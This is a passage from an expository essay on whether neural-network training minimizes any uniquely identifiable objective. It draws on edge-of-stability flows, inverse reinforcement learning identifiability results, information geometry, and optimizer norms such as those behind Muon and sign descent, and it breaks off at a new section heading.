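dθ̄/dt = −½(∇L(θ̄ + xu) + ∇L(θ̄ − xu)),

du/dt = 2(Hu − (uᵀHu)u),

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

For given u and x, the center descends the average of L at the two ends. The direction ascends curvature, turning toward the direction in which curvature is greatest. The magnitude grows when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrinks when it is below.

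These three motions do not amount to steepest descent on the averaged loss. In the valley with step size 0.1, the equations become ds/dt = 0.03 − x²/2 and dx/dt = (s − 20)x, and z falls at the rate 0.04. The pair (s, x) circles forever. If it starts at s = 20 and x = 0.01, x climbs to about 0.72 in each cycle and s swings between about 19.6 and 20.4. The averaged loss rises for part of the cycle, and the nominal loss at the center rises whenever x² is greater than 1/6. Over a full cycle, the nominal loss falls at an average rate of 0.0016, as the central flow predicts, but it is no longer guaranteed to fall at every moment. In this example, describing the motion in more detail weakens the case for calling L a descent function.

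The experiments do not show that one flow predicts gradient descent best. Regis and Chewi started their comparison after the oscillations had settled. Rod Flow stayed closer to gradient descent than the central flow did on a convolutional network, but not on a simple feedforward network or a transformer. Marion started a small feedforward network before the edge of stability and found that the sharpness drifted upward under Rod Flow, as it does under gradient flow. Before the oscillation begins, the gradients at the rod's two ends consist mostly of the ordinary gradient at its center, so Σ does not start growing exponentially when the sharpness passes 2/η. Edge Flow has that growth built in, and it reproduced the way the sharpness first overshoots the threshold and then oscillates around it, but the frequency of the oscillations depended on numerical settings.

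Other update rules need still more variables. In *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), the rod includes Adam's running average of past gradients as well as the parameters, because the two oscillate together. The running average of squared gradients needs its own equation. For momentum alone, in the version that averages past gradients, the sharpness threshold is (2/η)(1 + β)/(1 − β), or 38/η at β = 0.9. Adding variables to the state improves predictions at the edge of stability without identifying a better function of the parameters to descend.

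A defender of view one can reply that a flow need only predict the slow, averaged path, which the central flow often does well enough. When Marion compared Edge Flow and the central flow on a convolutional network, they stayed closer to each other than either did to gradient descent, but only Edge Flow reproduced the swings in sharpness. Which flow predicts better depends on whether one wants to know where the parameters will be after thousands of steps or how the sharpness will change over the next few.

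## Would richer observation identify the loss?

Predicting a path more accurately does not single out one function, so an observer might collect other kinds of evidence, such as by watching the process in two environments or watching it learn as well as act. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's rewards from its behavior, has precise theorems about how much such evidence reveals. Most of these theorems concern agents that plan ahead. Optimizers do not plan ahead, so only some of the theorems apply to training.

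### Inferring rewards from behavior

In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions, and each action earns a reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and when γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy, whereas ordinary algorithms search for a good policy given the reward.

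Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed one of the first inverse algorithms in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a given domain. They also thought a reward often describes behavior much more compactly than a policy does. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) add that an observer who knows the actual reward can predict what the agent will do when its environment changes. This reason resembles the motivation for view two.

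Many rewards fit the same behavior. A constant reward fits any agent, for example, because all behavior is optimal when every action earns the same reward. Ng and Russell described the class of rewards that fit a policy and chose the one under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule gives a single reward, but that reward depends on the rule as well as on the behavior.

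In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had already found a large family of changes to the reward that never affect optimal behavior. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to every reward. In the discounted total, the potential of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only −Φ(starting state) is left, and the agent can't influence that. This change is called potential shaping. With γ = 1, it is like paying a hiker a dollar for every meter climbed and charging a dollar for every meter descended, so that all routes between the same two points pay the same.

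### What each kind of evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what an observer still cannot know after seeing unlimited data from one environment. Some of their results concern Boltzmann-rational agents, which sometimes choose worse actions but choose better ones exponentially more often.

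| Unlimited data on | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent that takes every optimal action sometimes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping, and moving reward between possible next states without changing its average |
| The total reward of every complete run | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and changes to transitions the agent cannot reach |
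| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments of runs | Changes to impossible transitions, and at least multiplication by a positive constant |

Noisy comparisons of two fragments reveal more than noiseless ones, which show only which fragment is better. If a judge errs more often when the fragments are close in value, the error rate also shows how far apart they are.

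More recent work confirms and extends these limits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for a fixed environment and discount factor, rewards for state-action pairs remain ambiguous up to shaping "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states, which matters for training because parameters vary continuously. Observing behavior also gives no information about the rewards of events that never occur.

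*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) traces the ambiguity to how a policy depends only on differences in value between actions, so raising the value of every action in a state by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. Researchers can add a normalization rule to pick one reward from the class, but on view three that rule is only a convention.

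### Comparing two environments

Cao and colleagues show exactly how much freedom remains. They consider entropy-regularized agents, which earn a bonus for being unpredictable and so choose every action with some positive probability. If λ sets the size of the bonus and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, every reward that fits the policy has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state).

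Here v can be any function of the state. It is also the value function, which gives the total reward the agent expects from each state onward, including the bonus. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward has 40 unknown numbers. The policy gives only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the 10 values of v remain undetermined.

The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its own reward or for what it leads to. A student who studies every evening may enjoy studying or may want to pass an exam. Suppose that studying earns r now and V at the next step, that resting earns nothing at either, and that λ = 1. The log-odds of studying are then r + γV, so one student's behavior determines only this sum. Observing a second student with the same rewards but a different γ determines both r and V. If the log-odds are 2 for a student with γ = 0.9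 and 1.2 for a student with γ = 0.5, then V is 2 and r is 0.2.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two entropy-regularized agents share a reward but have different discount factors or environments, their policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided the two settings differ enough. The settings don't differ enough if some non-constant change in one agent's values can mimic a change in the other's.

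A reward that fits one environment may be useless in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward may depend on the next state, data from one environment can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever a second environment's transitions differ. But *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that the reward transfers, even when they do not fully identify it.

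### Splitting behavior into a planner and a reward

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy. They ask whether an observer can infer both the planner and the reward from the policy.

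Their first theorem is that any reward is compatible with any policy if the planner is unconstrained. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Observing the agent in more environments need not remove this ambiguity, unlike the one that Cao and colleagues resolve.

One might hope to exclude such a planner by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They then construct three degenerate pairs that fit any policy:

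- a planner that always produces the policy, with a reward of zero
- a greedy planner, which maximizes the next reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for all others
- a planner that minimizes the next reward, with the negative of the previous reward

Applying the planner in any correct pair to its reward produces the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct one, so simplicity does not exclude them. Simplicity does not determine the sign of the reward either, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behavior the same and adds almost no length.

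The argument depends on the programming language, since an artificial language could give the preferred pair a very short description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They conjecture that a sensible account of a person's biases and preferences is much longer than the degenerate pairs, and their evidence for this is qualitative.

A simplicity prior is more useful when the planner is known. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the formula for all the rewards that fit a policy and uses priors that favor sparse or low-rank ones. This method can select a reward for an assumed type of agent, but it does not test whether the agent is of that type.

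### Training as behavior

The theorems can be applied to training with the following dictionary.

| Reinforcement learning | Training |
|---|---|
| State | Parameters, θ |
| Action | Update, u |
| Environment | Rule that moves the parameters from θ to θ + u |
| Reward | Fall in the loss |
| Planner | Optimizer and its metric |
| Policy | Rule that gives the update at each θ |

Suppose that each step earns the amount by which it lowers the loss. Without discounting, the total over T steps is

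[L(θ₀) − L(θ₁)] + [L(θ₁) − L(θ₂)] + … = L(θ₀) − L(θ_T).

In the running example, with the fall in the loss as the reward, ten steps of gradient descent from (1, 1) receive a total of 2.5 − 0.061 = 2.439. Any other path between the same two points receives the same total, even one that passes through (100, 100). This reward is the potential-shaping term for Φ = −L and γ = 1. For an agent that plans the whole run, it affects only where the agent chooses to stop, not the path it takes there.

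To obtain gradient descent, the agent must consider only the next step and incur a penalty for the length of each update. If it approximates the fall in the loss from an update u by −∇L·u, and the penalty is ‖u‖²/(2η), its best update is −η∇L. Measuring length with a metric M changes this to −ηM⁻¹∇L. The linear approximation matters too. With step size 0.1, an agent that used the exact fall in the loss would multiply y by 0.714 at each step instead of 0.6.

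Given ten steps and the same penalty for length, a far-sighted agent would take a different path, moving in a straight line from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.2). Its final loss plus penalties would total 0.65, compared with 1.54 for gradient descent, which reaches a lower loss but incurs much larger penalties for its large early steps. Gradient descent is therefore far from an optimal planner for this reward.

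### A different loss for each planner

An observer who wrongly assumes foresight can recover a unique function that is not the loss. Suppose that an agent moves continuously, pays half its squared speed, and also pays a running cost q(θ) that depends on its position. Costs at time t in the future count e^(−ρt) as much as present ones, where ρ is the discount rate. Let V(θ) be the lowest possible total cost from θ. By a standard result in optimal control, the best velocity is −∇V, and

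ρV = q − ½‖∇V‖².

For this velocity to match gradient flow on L, V must equal L up to a constant. Also up to a constant, the running cost is therefore

q = ρL + ½‖∇L‖².

In the running example, this gives the following functions. The table rescales each so that x² has a coefficient of 1.

| Assumed discount rate ρ | Inferred running cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | x² + 16y² |
| 1 | x² + 10y² |
| 10 | x² + 5.1y² |
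| Very large | Close to x² + 4y², the loss |

All these agents follow exactly the same flow from every starting point. An observer can infer the running cost q from the flow only after assuming a discount rate ρ, which the flow doesn't determine. Dividing q by ρ gives L + ‖∇L‖²/(2ρ), which for ρ = 2/η is the modified loss of view one. Here, though, it is the running cost of a far-sighted agent that follows the gradient flow of L itself.

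A second environment can separate these agents, as the theorem of Cao and colleagues suggests. Suppose the program stores a parameter w and the model uses y = w/2, so that a change in w changes y by half as much. Gradient flow on the stored parameters then shrinks y at a rate of 1. The agent with ρ = 0 would shrink y at a rate of 2, because it still has the running cost (x² + 16y²)/2 but is now penalized for its speed in w.

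### Which theorems survive the translation

The theorem about two discount factors has little direct use for training, because an ordinary optimizer ignores future rewards, which fixes its discount factor at γ = 0. The formula of Cao and colleagues then leaves only the term v(s) free. In training, this term depends only on the current parameters, so it adds the same amount to the reward of every possible update and cannot affect which one is chosen. If the observer also knows the metric, the updates determine the loss up to a constant, as the whole flow does. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent, and this assumption fits gradient descent better than it fits people.

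Their proof also requires the agent to choose every action with positive probability, whereas gradient descent on the full dataset is deterministic. Random batches add noise, but that noise doesn't make better updates exponentially more likely. It can still help identify the losses. In the example with two batches, whose losses are 3(θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2, each update with a step size of 0.1 is either −0.3(θ − 1) or −0.1(θ + 1). Recording both kinds of update reveals each batch's loss up to a constant, whereas the average update reveals only the average of the two losses. The theorems about comparing runs have no counterpart here, because an ordinary optimizer never compares runs.

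Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to training, since it does not assume that the planner is optimal. Gradient ascent on −L produces the same updates as gradient descent on L. The program that just multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 4η corresponds to the planner that ignores its reward. Their conjecture that the sensible account is unusually long does not apply, because the loss and gradient descent together usually make a short program.

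Even so, simplicity does not single out the loss as the objective. If we judge the function alone, (x² + y²)/2 looks simpler than L, with the number 4 moved into the metric. If we judge the whole description, the shortest program for a large network's updates probably computes L somewhere, which is a reason to mention L when describing training. But a degenerate description could do the same computation inside the planner and set the reward to zero.

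Editing the loss would provide evidence against a planner that ignores its reward (view two relies on such edits). It would not distinguish descent on L from ascent on −L, because every edit to one has an equivalent edit to the other. This ambiguity seems harmless, since the two descriptions differ only in sign.

### Watching an agent learn

The closest match to training is a setting where an observer watches an agent while it is still learning. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that the agent adjusts its policy parameters by gradient steps and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each update gives linear equations for the unknown weights, and the observer finds the weights that best fit all the updates.

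In the running example, suppose that the loss is a weighted sum of x²/2 and y²/2. At step size 0.1, the first update from (1, 1) is (−0.1, −0.4), so the weights must be 1 and 4. Adding xy as a third feature leaves three unknowns and two equations, but the second update shows that its weight is zero. Some features' weights would remain undetermined however long the run continued, such as that of (y − xᵖ)² with p ≈ 4.85, which has zero gradient at every point this run visits.

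Ramponi and colleagues state the general requirement as a rank condition, meaning that the equations must be independent enough to have a unique solution. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a similar condition for games. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies cannot recover the exact reward if the relevant linear system is not invertible. The paper's goal is therefore to find a reward that produces approximately the same responses as the true one.

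Ramponi and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid whose five regions had reward weights of −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. They recovered the weights from a single learning step when they could estimate the gradients accurately, but needed more steps when the estimates were noisier. The method also worked for some learners that did not use gradient steps on the policy. In two simulated robot tasks, they recovered rewards from the learner's tenth to twentieth steps. These rewards could train a new agent, though it learned more slowly in one of the tasks.

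These successes depend on what the observer assumes about the learner. In the running example, an observer who assumed the metric diag(1, 1/4) would infer weights of 1 and 1 from the same data, and therefore the loss (x² + y²)/2. If the learning rates are unknown, the observer also cannot determine the scale of the weights (see view three). Ramponi and colleagues normalized the weights before comparing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) considers an observer who sees only the learner's states and actions and must first estimate the policy parameters. Someone who trains a neural network can record its parameters directly.

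### Inferring the learning rule

Neuroscientists want to know which rule changes the connections between neurons during learning, whether or not that rule lowers a loss. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether recordings could reveal the rule in artificial networks, where they knew which rule each network used.

They ran 1,056 training experiments with four learning rules: gradient descent with momentum, Adam, feedback alignment, and information alignment, which also adjusts the feedback weights. The experiments covered ten architectures and four tasks, with different batch sizes and random seeds. For each network, they saved 21 checkpoints over 100 passes through the data and computed summary statistics, such as the median weight in a layer. They then trained classifiers to identify the rule from these statistics,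 without including the architecture or the loss as inputs.

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best classifier, a combination of many decision trees, rarely confused one rule with another and did almost as well on architectures it had not seen. The classifiers confused Adam with momentum more often than they confused the two alignment rules. Nayebi and colleagues think this is because the statistics reflect the direction of an update more than its size. Checkpoints spread widely over training were more useful than the same number close together. Noise made the weights much less informative, but unit activity remained fairly reliable.

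This experiment shows that an observer can learn a good deal about the planner without knowing the loss. But the classifiers were trained on many examples of each rule and had only four to choose from, which is much easier than showing that no other rule would fit.

*Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* reports a simulation with a much larger set of candidate rules. The researchers simulated a linear network with three input neurons for 200 time steps. Its connections followed Oja's rule, under which the weights come to match the direction in which the inputs vary most. A second neural network, flexible enough to represent many rules, then learned to produce similar output activity. A third network, trained to tell the real outputs from the imitations, could not do so reliably. Yet the rules the second network found changed the weights very differently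 from Oja's rule, and the weights did not settle in the direction in which the inputs vary most.

In the paper's public reviews, two reviewers point out that the method apparently matched only the outputs and ignored how they depended on the inputs. One of them adds that Oja's rule is a polynomial, so sufficiently rich data should identify it in principle. The same reviewer notes that another team claimed to have recovered the rule with a different fitting method. The ambiguity may therefore come from limited recordings and the fitting procedure rather than from the rules themselves. Another reviewer suggests using the method to design experiments that would distinguish the candidate rules. These objections are persuasive, and in this case recording the weights would already have exposed the difference.

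Even exact knowledge of the rule would leave its objective open. If the inputs average zero and have covariance matrix C, then with small steps Oja's rule moves the weights w according to

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w.

In general, the flow of Oja's rule is not steepest descent on any function under Euclidean distance, because its cross-derivatives differ. But wherever wᵀCw is positive, it is steepest descent on ½‖w‖² − ½ln(wᵀCw), under a metric that divides squared Euclidean lengths by wᵀCw. Even an observer who had recovered the rule perfectly would need a reason to choose one metric over the other before saying what, if anything, the rule minimizes.

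## Is any measure of distance between parameters privileged?

The ambiguity in Oja's rule, like most of the earlier ones, would disappear if we had a good reason to measure distance in one particular way, because a flow that is steepest descent under a known metric determines its function up to a constant. On a region with holes, however, such a function may not exist even when the cross-derivatives are equal. For example, the field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) has equal cross-derivatives everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. But it circles the origin, and a function that keeps falling around a circle cannot return to its starting value.

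### Euclidean distance depends on the coordinates

Plain gradient descent uses Euclidean distance between the parameter values that the program stores. Surace and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this choice with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. This works if the map is accurate. If the map is sheared, so that its grid squares become slanted parallelograms, the same method gives a different route over the mountain. The mountaineer could find out which map is accurate by measuring distances on the ground, but a list of parameters has no comparable independent distances to check against.

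An observer of the running example faces the same problem. Suppose she records y in units twice as large, as w = y/2. The flow is then dx/dt = −x and dw/dt = −4w, which under Euclidean distance in x and w descends (x² + 4w²)/2. In the old units, that is (x² + y²)/2, so a change of units is enough to produce this rival to L. If she instead applies a shear, recording x and w = x + y, the flow becomes dx/dt = −x and dw/dt = 3x − 4w. The cross-derivatives are now unequal, 0 and 3, so the flow descends no function under Euclidean distance in these coordinates.

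Changing the coordinates inside the program changes the motion itself. Surace and colleagues consider fitting a normal distribution to a fixed one with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 by minimizing the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. A program could store the mean with either the standard deviation, the variance or the precision (1 divided by the variance). The table shows how gradient flow starts from mean 3 and standard deviation 4 in each case.

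| Stored with the mean | Rate of change of the mean | Rate of change of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0625 | −0.17 |
| Variance | 0.0625 | −0.0027 |
| Precision | 0.0625 | −176 |

All three programs descend the same function of the distribution but take very different paths. Thomas, Dann and Brunskill (2017) ran a similar experiment in *Decoupling Learning Rules from Representations*, with gradient steps on 100,000 samples. When they stored the fourth power of the standard deviation, the fit was still far from the best after 200,000 steps.

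A program stores definite numbers, so its coordinates are a fact about it, and this explains why the three programs behave differently. It does not show that Euclidean distance is right in general, because the programmer could have chosen different coordinates.

### The Fisher metric and Chentsov's theorem

The Fisher metric measures distance between probability distributions themselves instead of the numbers that describe them. When the probabilities pᵢ change by small amounts uᵢ, the squared length of the change is

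Σᵢ uᵢ²/pᵢ.

Under the Fisher metric, changing a coin's probability of heads from 0.50 to 0.51 has a squared length of 0.0004, while changing it from 0.98 to 0.99 has a squared length of about 0.0051. The metric doesn't depend on the coordinates, so in the normal distribution example, steepest descent under it starts by changing the mean at a rate of 1 and the standard deviation at a rate of −1.375, whichever quantity the program stores.

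The mathematician Nikolai Chentsov proved that the Fisher metric and its constant multiples are the only metrics that keep lengths the same whenever an outcome is split into several with fixed odds. For example, rolling a die each time a coin lands heads splits heads into several outcomes, but the rolls reveal nothing more about the coin. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) states the theorem for a family of metrics, with one for distributions over two outcomes, another for three outcomes, and so on.

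*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) sketches the proof. When all outcomes are equally likely, swapping them must not change the metric, so it must be a multiple of ordinary squared length. Uneven distributions can be reduced to this case by splitting outcomes. If two outcomes have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, splitting the likelier one in half gives three equally likely outcomes, where the metric is already known. The same method works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to the rest.

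The original theorem assumes finitely many outcomes, a metric for every number of outcomes at once, and lengths that come from an inner product. According to *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013), Chentsov and a coauthor suggested a way to go beyond finite sets of outcomes. But Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, points out that later versions for continuous data still allow an individual model to have another natural metric that doesn't extend to the much larger space of distributions those versions consider. Dowty rules out such metrics for exponential families, which include the normal distributions. His conditions concern only the model and closely related models: lengths must stay the same when the data are replaced by certain summaries that lose no information about the parameters, and squared lengths must grow n-fold when there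 are n independent observations.

None of these theorems involves a loss or a learning process. They also don't take into account how far apart the outcomes are, as the Wasserstein metric does. That metric measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For normal distributions on a line, it equals Euclidean distance in the mean and standard deviation, so the first row of the table also has a principled justification.

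A neural network classifier gives a separate distribution for each input, so someone also has to decide how to combine the lengths across inputs. Montúfar and colleagues compare summing the lengths, averaging them, and weighting each input by its frequency. Averaging instead of summing changes only the speed of steepest descent, but weighting by frequency can change its path. They conclude that the right choice depends on the problem.

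They also note that with redundant parameters the Fisher matrix is not positive definite. In Barrett and Dherin's model, whose output is abu, moving along a hyperbola of constant ab doesn't change the output, so the move has zero Fisher length. The metric therefore does not distinguish between the minima on that hyperbola, even though the step size affected which one training reached.

Even where the Fisher metric works well, it may be the wrong metric for a given process. Suppose that x and y in the running example are the estimated means of two normal variables with variances 1 and 1/4, and that the data have mean zero. Then L is the average negative log-likelihood, up to a constant, and the Fisher metric is diag(1, 4). Under this metric, gradient flow on L would be interpreted as minimizing (x² + 16y²)/2. This doesn't contradict Chentsov's theorem, because plain gradient descent doesn't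 use the Fisher metric.

### Is the natural gradient forced?

The statistician Shun-ichi Amari argued that learning should use the metric of the space in which the parameters lie. The resulting update, G⁻¹∇L for a metric G, is the natural gradient. As Thomas and colleagues present it, the argument assumes that we want to minimize L, that the space has metric G, and that we plan to use gradient descent. The choice of G therefore needs a separate argument, such as Chentsov's.

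Requiring independence of coordinates doesn't single out one measure of distance. Thomas and colleagues let the designer choose a distance between functions, such as the average squared difference between their outputs on any chosen distribution of inputs. The resulting update rules are as independent of the coordinates as the Fisher version. In both cases the independence is exact only for infinitely small steps. Suppose the fitted normal distribution already has the correct mean and its standard deviation is 4. One natural-gradient step of size 1 changes the standard deviation to 2.50 if the program stores it directly and to 2.75 if it stores the logarithm. With a step of size 0.1, the results are 3.850 and 3.853. For one class of one-parameter models, Thomas and colleagues prove that no rule is independent of the coordinates to second order, except the rule that leaves the parameter unchanged.

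Zhuravlev (2026), in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, makes the much stronger claim that certain observers "must use natural gradient descent" with the Fisher metric. The preprint belongs to a speculative physics program that treats the universe as an evolving network. These "persistent observers" are parts of the network that minimize their long-run error in predicting what happens at their boundary. The network is causally invariant, meaning that the order in which its rules apply doesn't affect which events cause which. Zhuravlev bases the claim on a postulate that, similarly, an observer's learning can't depend on how someone chooses to parameterize its internal model.

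The postulate is too weak to support the conclusion. Zhuravlev's formal definition requires only that when the parameters change from θ to φ(θ), the velocity changes by the chain rule. Every smooth motion satisfies this, including one that circles forever. Gradient flow under any metric also satisfies it, if the metric is converted along with the coordinates. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* likewise says that every metric converts properly between coordinates, and that only Chentsov's further requirement singles out Fisher's.

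In Zhuravlev's proof, the uniqueness comes from assuming steepest descent in a space that already has the Fisher metric. Zhuravlev also discusses an alternative metric from the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, which adds a "mass" term to a multiple of the Fisher matrix and converts between coordinates equally well. Zhuravlev describes the steepest-descent assumption as an addition to causal invariance, not a consequence of it, and in a section on limitations makes the more modest and accurate claim that the work shows consistency rather than a derivation. Computer programs don't have to use the natural gradient, since the three in the table work well without it.

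### Optimizers with a norm of their own

Many optimizers are easier to describe with a norm, a more general measure of length that need not come from a matrix M. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, define a steepest-descent step under a norm as the update u that minimizes

∇L·u + (λ/2)‖u‖²,

where λ sets the penalty on length. The Euclidean norm gives gradient descent with step size 1/λ.

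The maximum norm counts only the largest entry of u. Once one parameter has moved by some amount, the others can move just as far at no extra cost, so the best update moves all of them equally:

u = −(‖∇L‖₁/λ) sign(∇L).

At (1, 1) in the running example, the gradient is (1, 4) and the update is (−5, −5)/λ. Sign descent moves in this direction, as does Adam without its running averages.

For a weight matrix, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Steepest descent under this norm makes all nonzero singular values of the update equal. If the gradient is diag(4, 1), the update is proportional to diag(−1, −1). Bernstein and Newhouse show that Shampoo, an optimizer that rescales the gradient matrix from both sides using past gradients, reduces to this rule when it uses only the current gradient. Muon applies the same operation to an average of recent gradients.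 *Spectral Allocation* (2026) calls the spectral-norm account the prevailing view of Muon.

However, *PolarGrad* (2025) notes that Adam in its usual form, with the averages, can't be written directly as steepest descent under a distance-like function. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a looser connection. The maximum norm of a vector is the greatest weighted Euclidean length it can have when the weights on its squared entries add up to 1. Sign descent's convergence guarantee depends on how smooth the loss is under the maximum norm, whereas Adam's depends on how smooth the loss is under the weighted length with the best single set of weights. The second condition is at least as demanding, and can be stricter by a factor of up to the number of parameters.

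### Why a norm may not identify the function

Neither the maximum norm nor the spectral norm comes from an inner product. Lengths that do come from one obey the parallelogram law,

‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖².

Any norm defined by a matrix M, as ‖x‖ = √(xᵀMx), satisfies ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖². For u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the maximum norm gives 2 on the left and 4 on the right, so no M can reproduce it. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) observes that the map from gradient to update is nonlinear for such a norm.

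This undermines the hope that fixing a distance would identify the function. An inner product lets an observer recover the gradient from the velocity by multiplying by M. Under the maximum norm, the vectors of length 1 form a square in two dimensions, and many different gradients lead to the same corner. Compare L with

F = xy + 3y²/2.

Where x and y are both positive, the partial derivatives of L are x and 4y, and those of F are y and x + 3y. All four are positive, and each pair adds up to x + 4y. Steepest descent under the maximum norm therefore gives both functions the same velocity there, −(x + 4y)(1, 1)/λ. Yet the functions differ by (x − y)²/2, which is not constant. Even someone who knew the norm and observed the speed and direction everywhere in this quadrant could not tell them apart.

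The spectral norm has the same defect. An observer can recover the sum of the gradient's singular values but not their relative sizes. Under a norm whose unit ball has no corners, an observer could still recover the gradient, so the defect comes from the corners rather than from nonlinearity alone.

### Does an optimizer's design fix the distance?

Bernstein and Newhouse describe the norms implicit in Adam and Shampoo as "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest choosing norms deliberately. They want a norm that limits how far the loss can rise above its linear approximation, and they prove such a bound with the spectral norm for a linear model with squared error and inputs of a standard size. They also want the norm to suit the layer's function. An embedding table, which assigns a vector to each word or word fragment, would get a norm based on its longest column, while an ordinary linear layer would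 get a rescaled spectral norm.

*MuonIO* (2026) continues this work on embedding tables and the output layers of language models. There are also many ways to combine the layers' norms into one for the whole network, and *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) tests many of them. These are engineering reasons for preferring one norm to another, and the right choice can differ between networks.

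Chang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Muse* that rearranging a weight matrix into another shape only relabels the entries for gradient descent, but changes Muon's geometry. For example, Muon turns the gradient diag(4, 1) into a matrix with equal diagonal entries, but if the same gradient is written as the single row (4, 0, 0, 1), Muon gives about (0.97, 0, 0, 0.24). In language models with 130 million and 600 million parameters, long, thin shapes worked less well than the original ones, but shapes close to square worked about as well, so performance does not single out the original layout.

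In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) replaced the gradient's singular values with random positive numbers and matched Muon's performance in training small language models. They also tried raising the singular values to various powers. The powers that worked best in their GPT-2 tests were negative, so the update was smallest in the directions where the gradient was largest. They prove that steepest descent cannot produce such an update under any norm that is unaffected by rotating the matrix's rows and columns.

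These experiments are strong evidence that the spectral norm is not what makes Muon work well. But Muon without averaging is still steepest descent under that norm. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (Huang, 2026) lists several other interpretations of the same update, including one in which Muon with decoupled weight decay minimizes the loss inside a ball defined by the spectral norm, and argues that such explanations can complement one another.

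The code narrows the choice of distance, but not always to one. Sign descent, for example, is steepest descent on L under the maximum norm, apart from its speed. It is also steepest descent under a metric that stretches each direction by |∂ⱼL|. The fixed norm seems the better description because it stays the same when someone edits the loss, while the metric has to change. By this standard, the distance for plain gradient descent is Euclidean distance in its stored parameters. But the second program under view two, which differentiates (x² + y²)/2, has the metric diag(1, 1/4) and produces the same flow. Reading the code therefore gives a distance for each program, but no single distance for the flow they share.

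Brains have no code we can read to find the metric, so Surace and colleagues suggest biological principles for choosing one. Two parameter changes might count as equally long if they use the same amount of metabolic energy, or if they have the same relative size, as Weber's law suggests for perception. The metric might also have to treat neurons of the same type alike. Surace and colleagues see no clear reason why natural selection would favor the Fisher metric, whatever its mathematical merits.

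In some physical systems, one can measure the metric directly. For a bead drifting through syrup at a steady temperature, friction corresponds to M, and the covariance of the bead's random jitter is proportional to M⁻¹. Recording the jitter gives the metric up to a constant factor, and the average drift then gives the potential energy up to a factor and an added constant. This method doesn't work for neural network training, because the noise comes from differences between batches and its covariance depends on the data even when the program's metric is Euclidean.

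## What happens when the loss or the step size is changed by experiment

Besides recording how the parameters move, an experimenter can change one entry in the training program and run it again. View two defines the objective by the results of such changes, and view one suggests a prediction about them. If gradient descent really minimizes the modified loss, L + (η/4)‖∇L‖², one might expect that adding the extra term to the code would not change the path.

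### Writing the modified loss into the code

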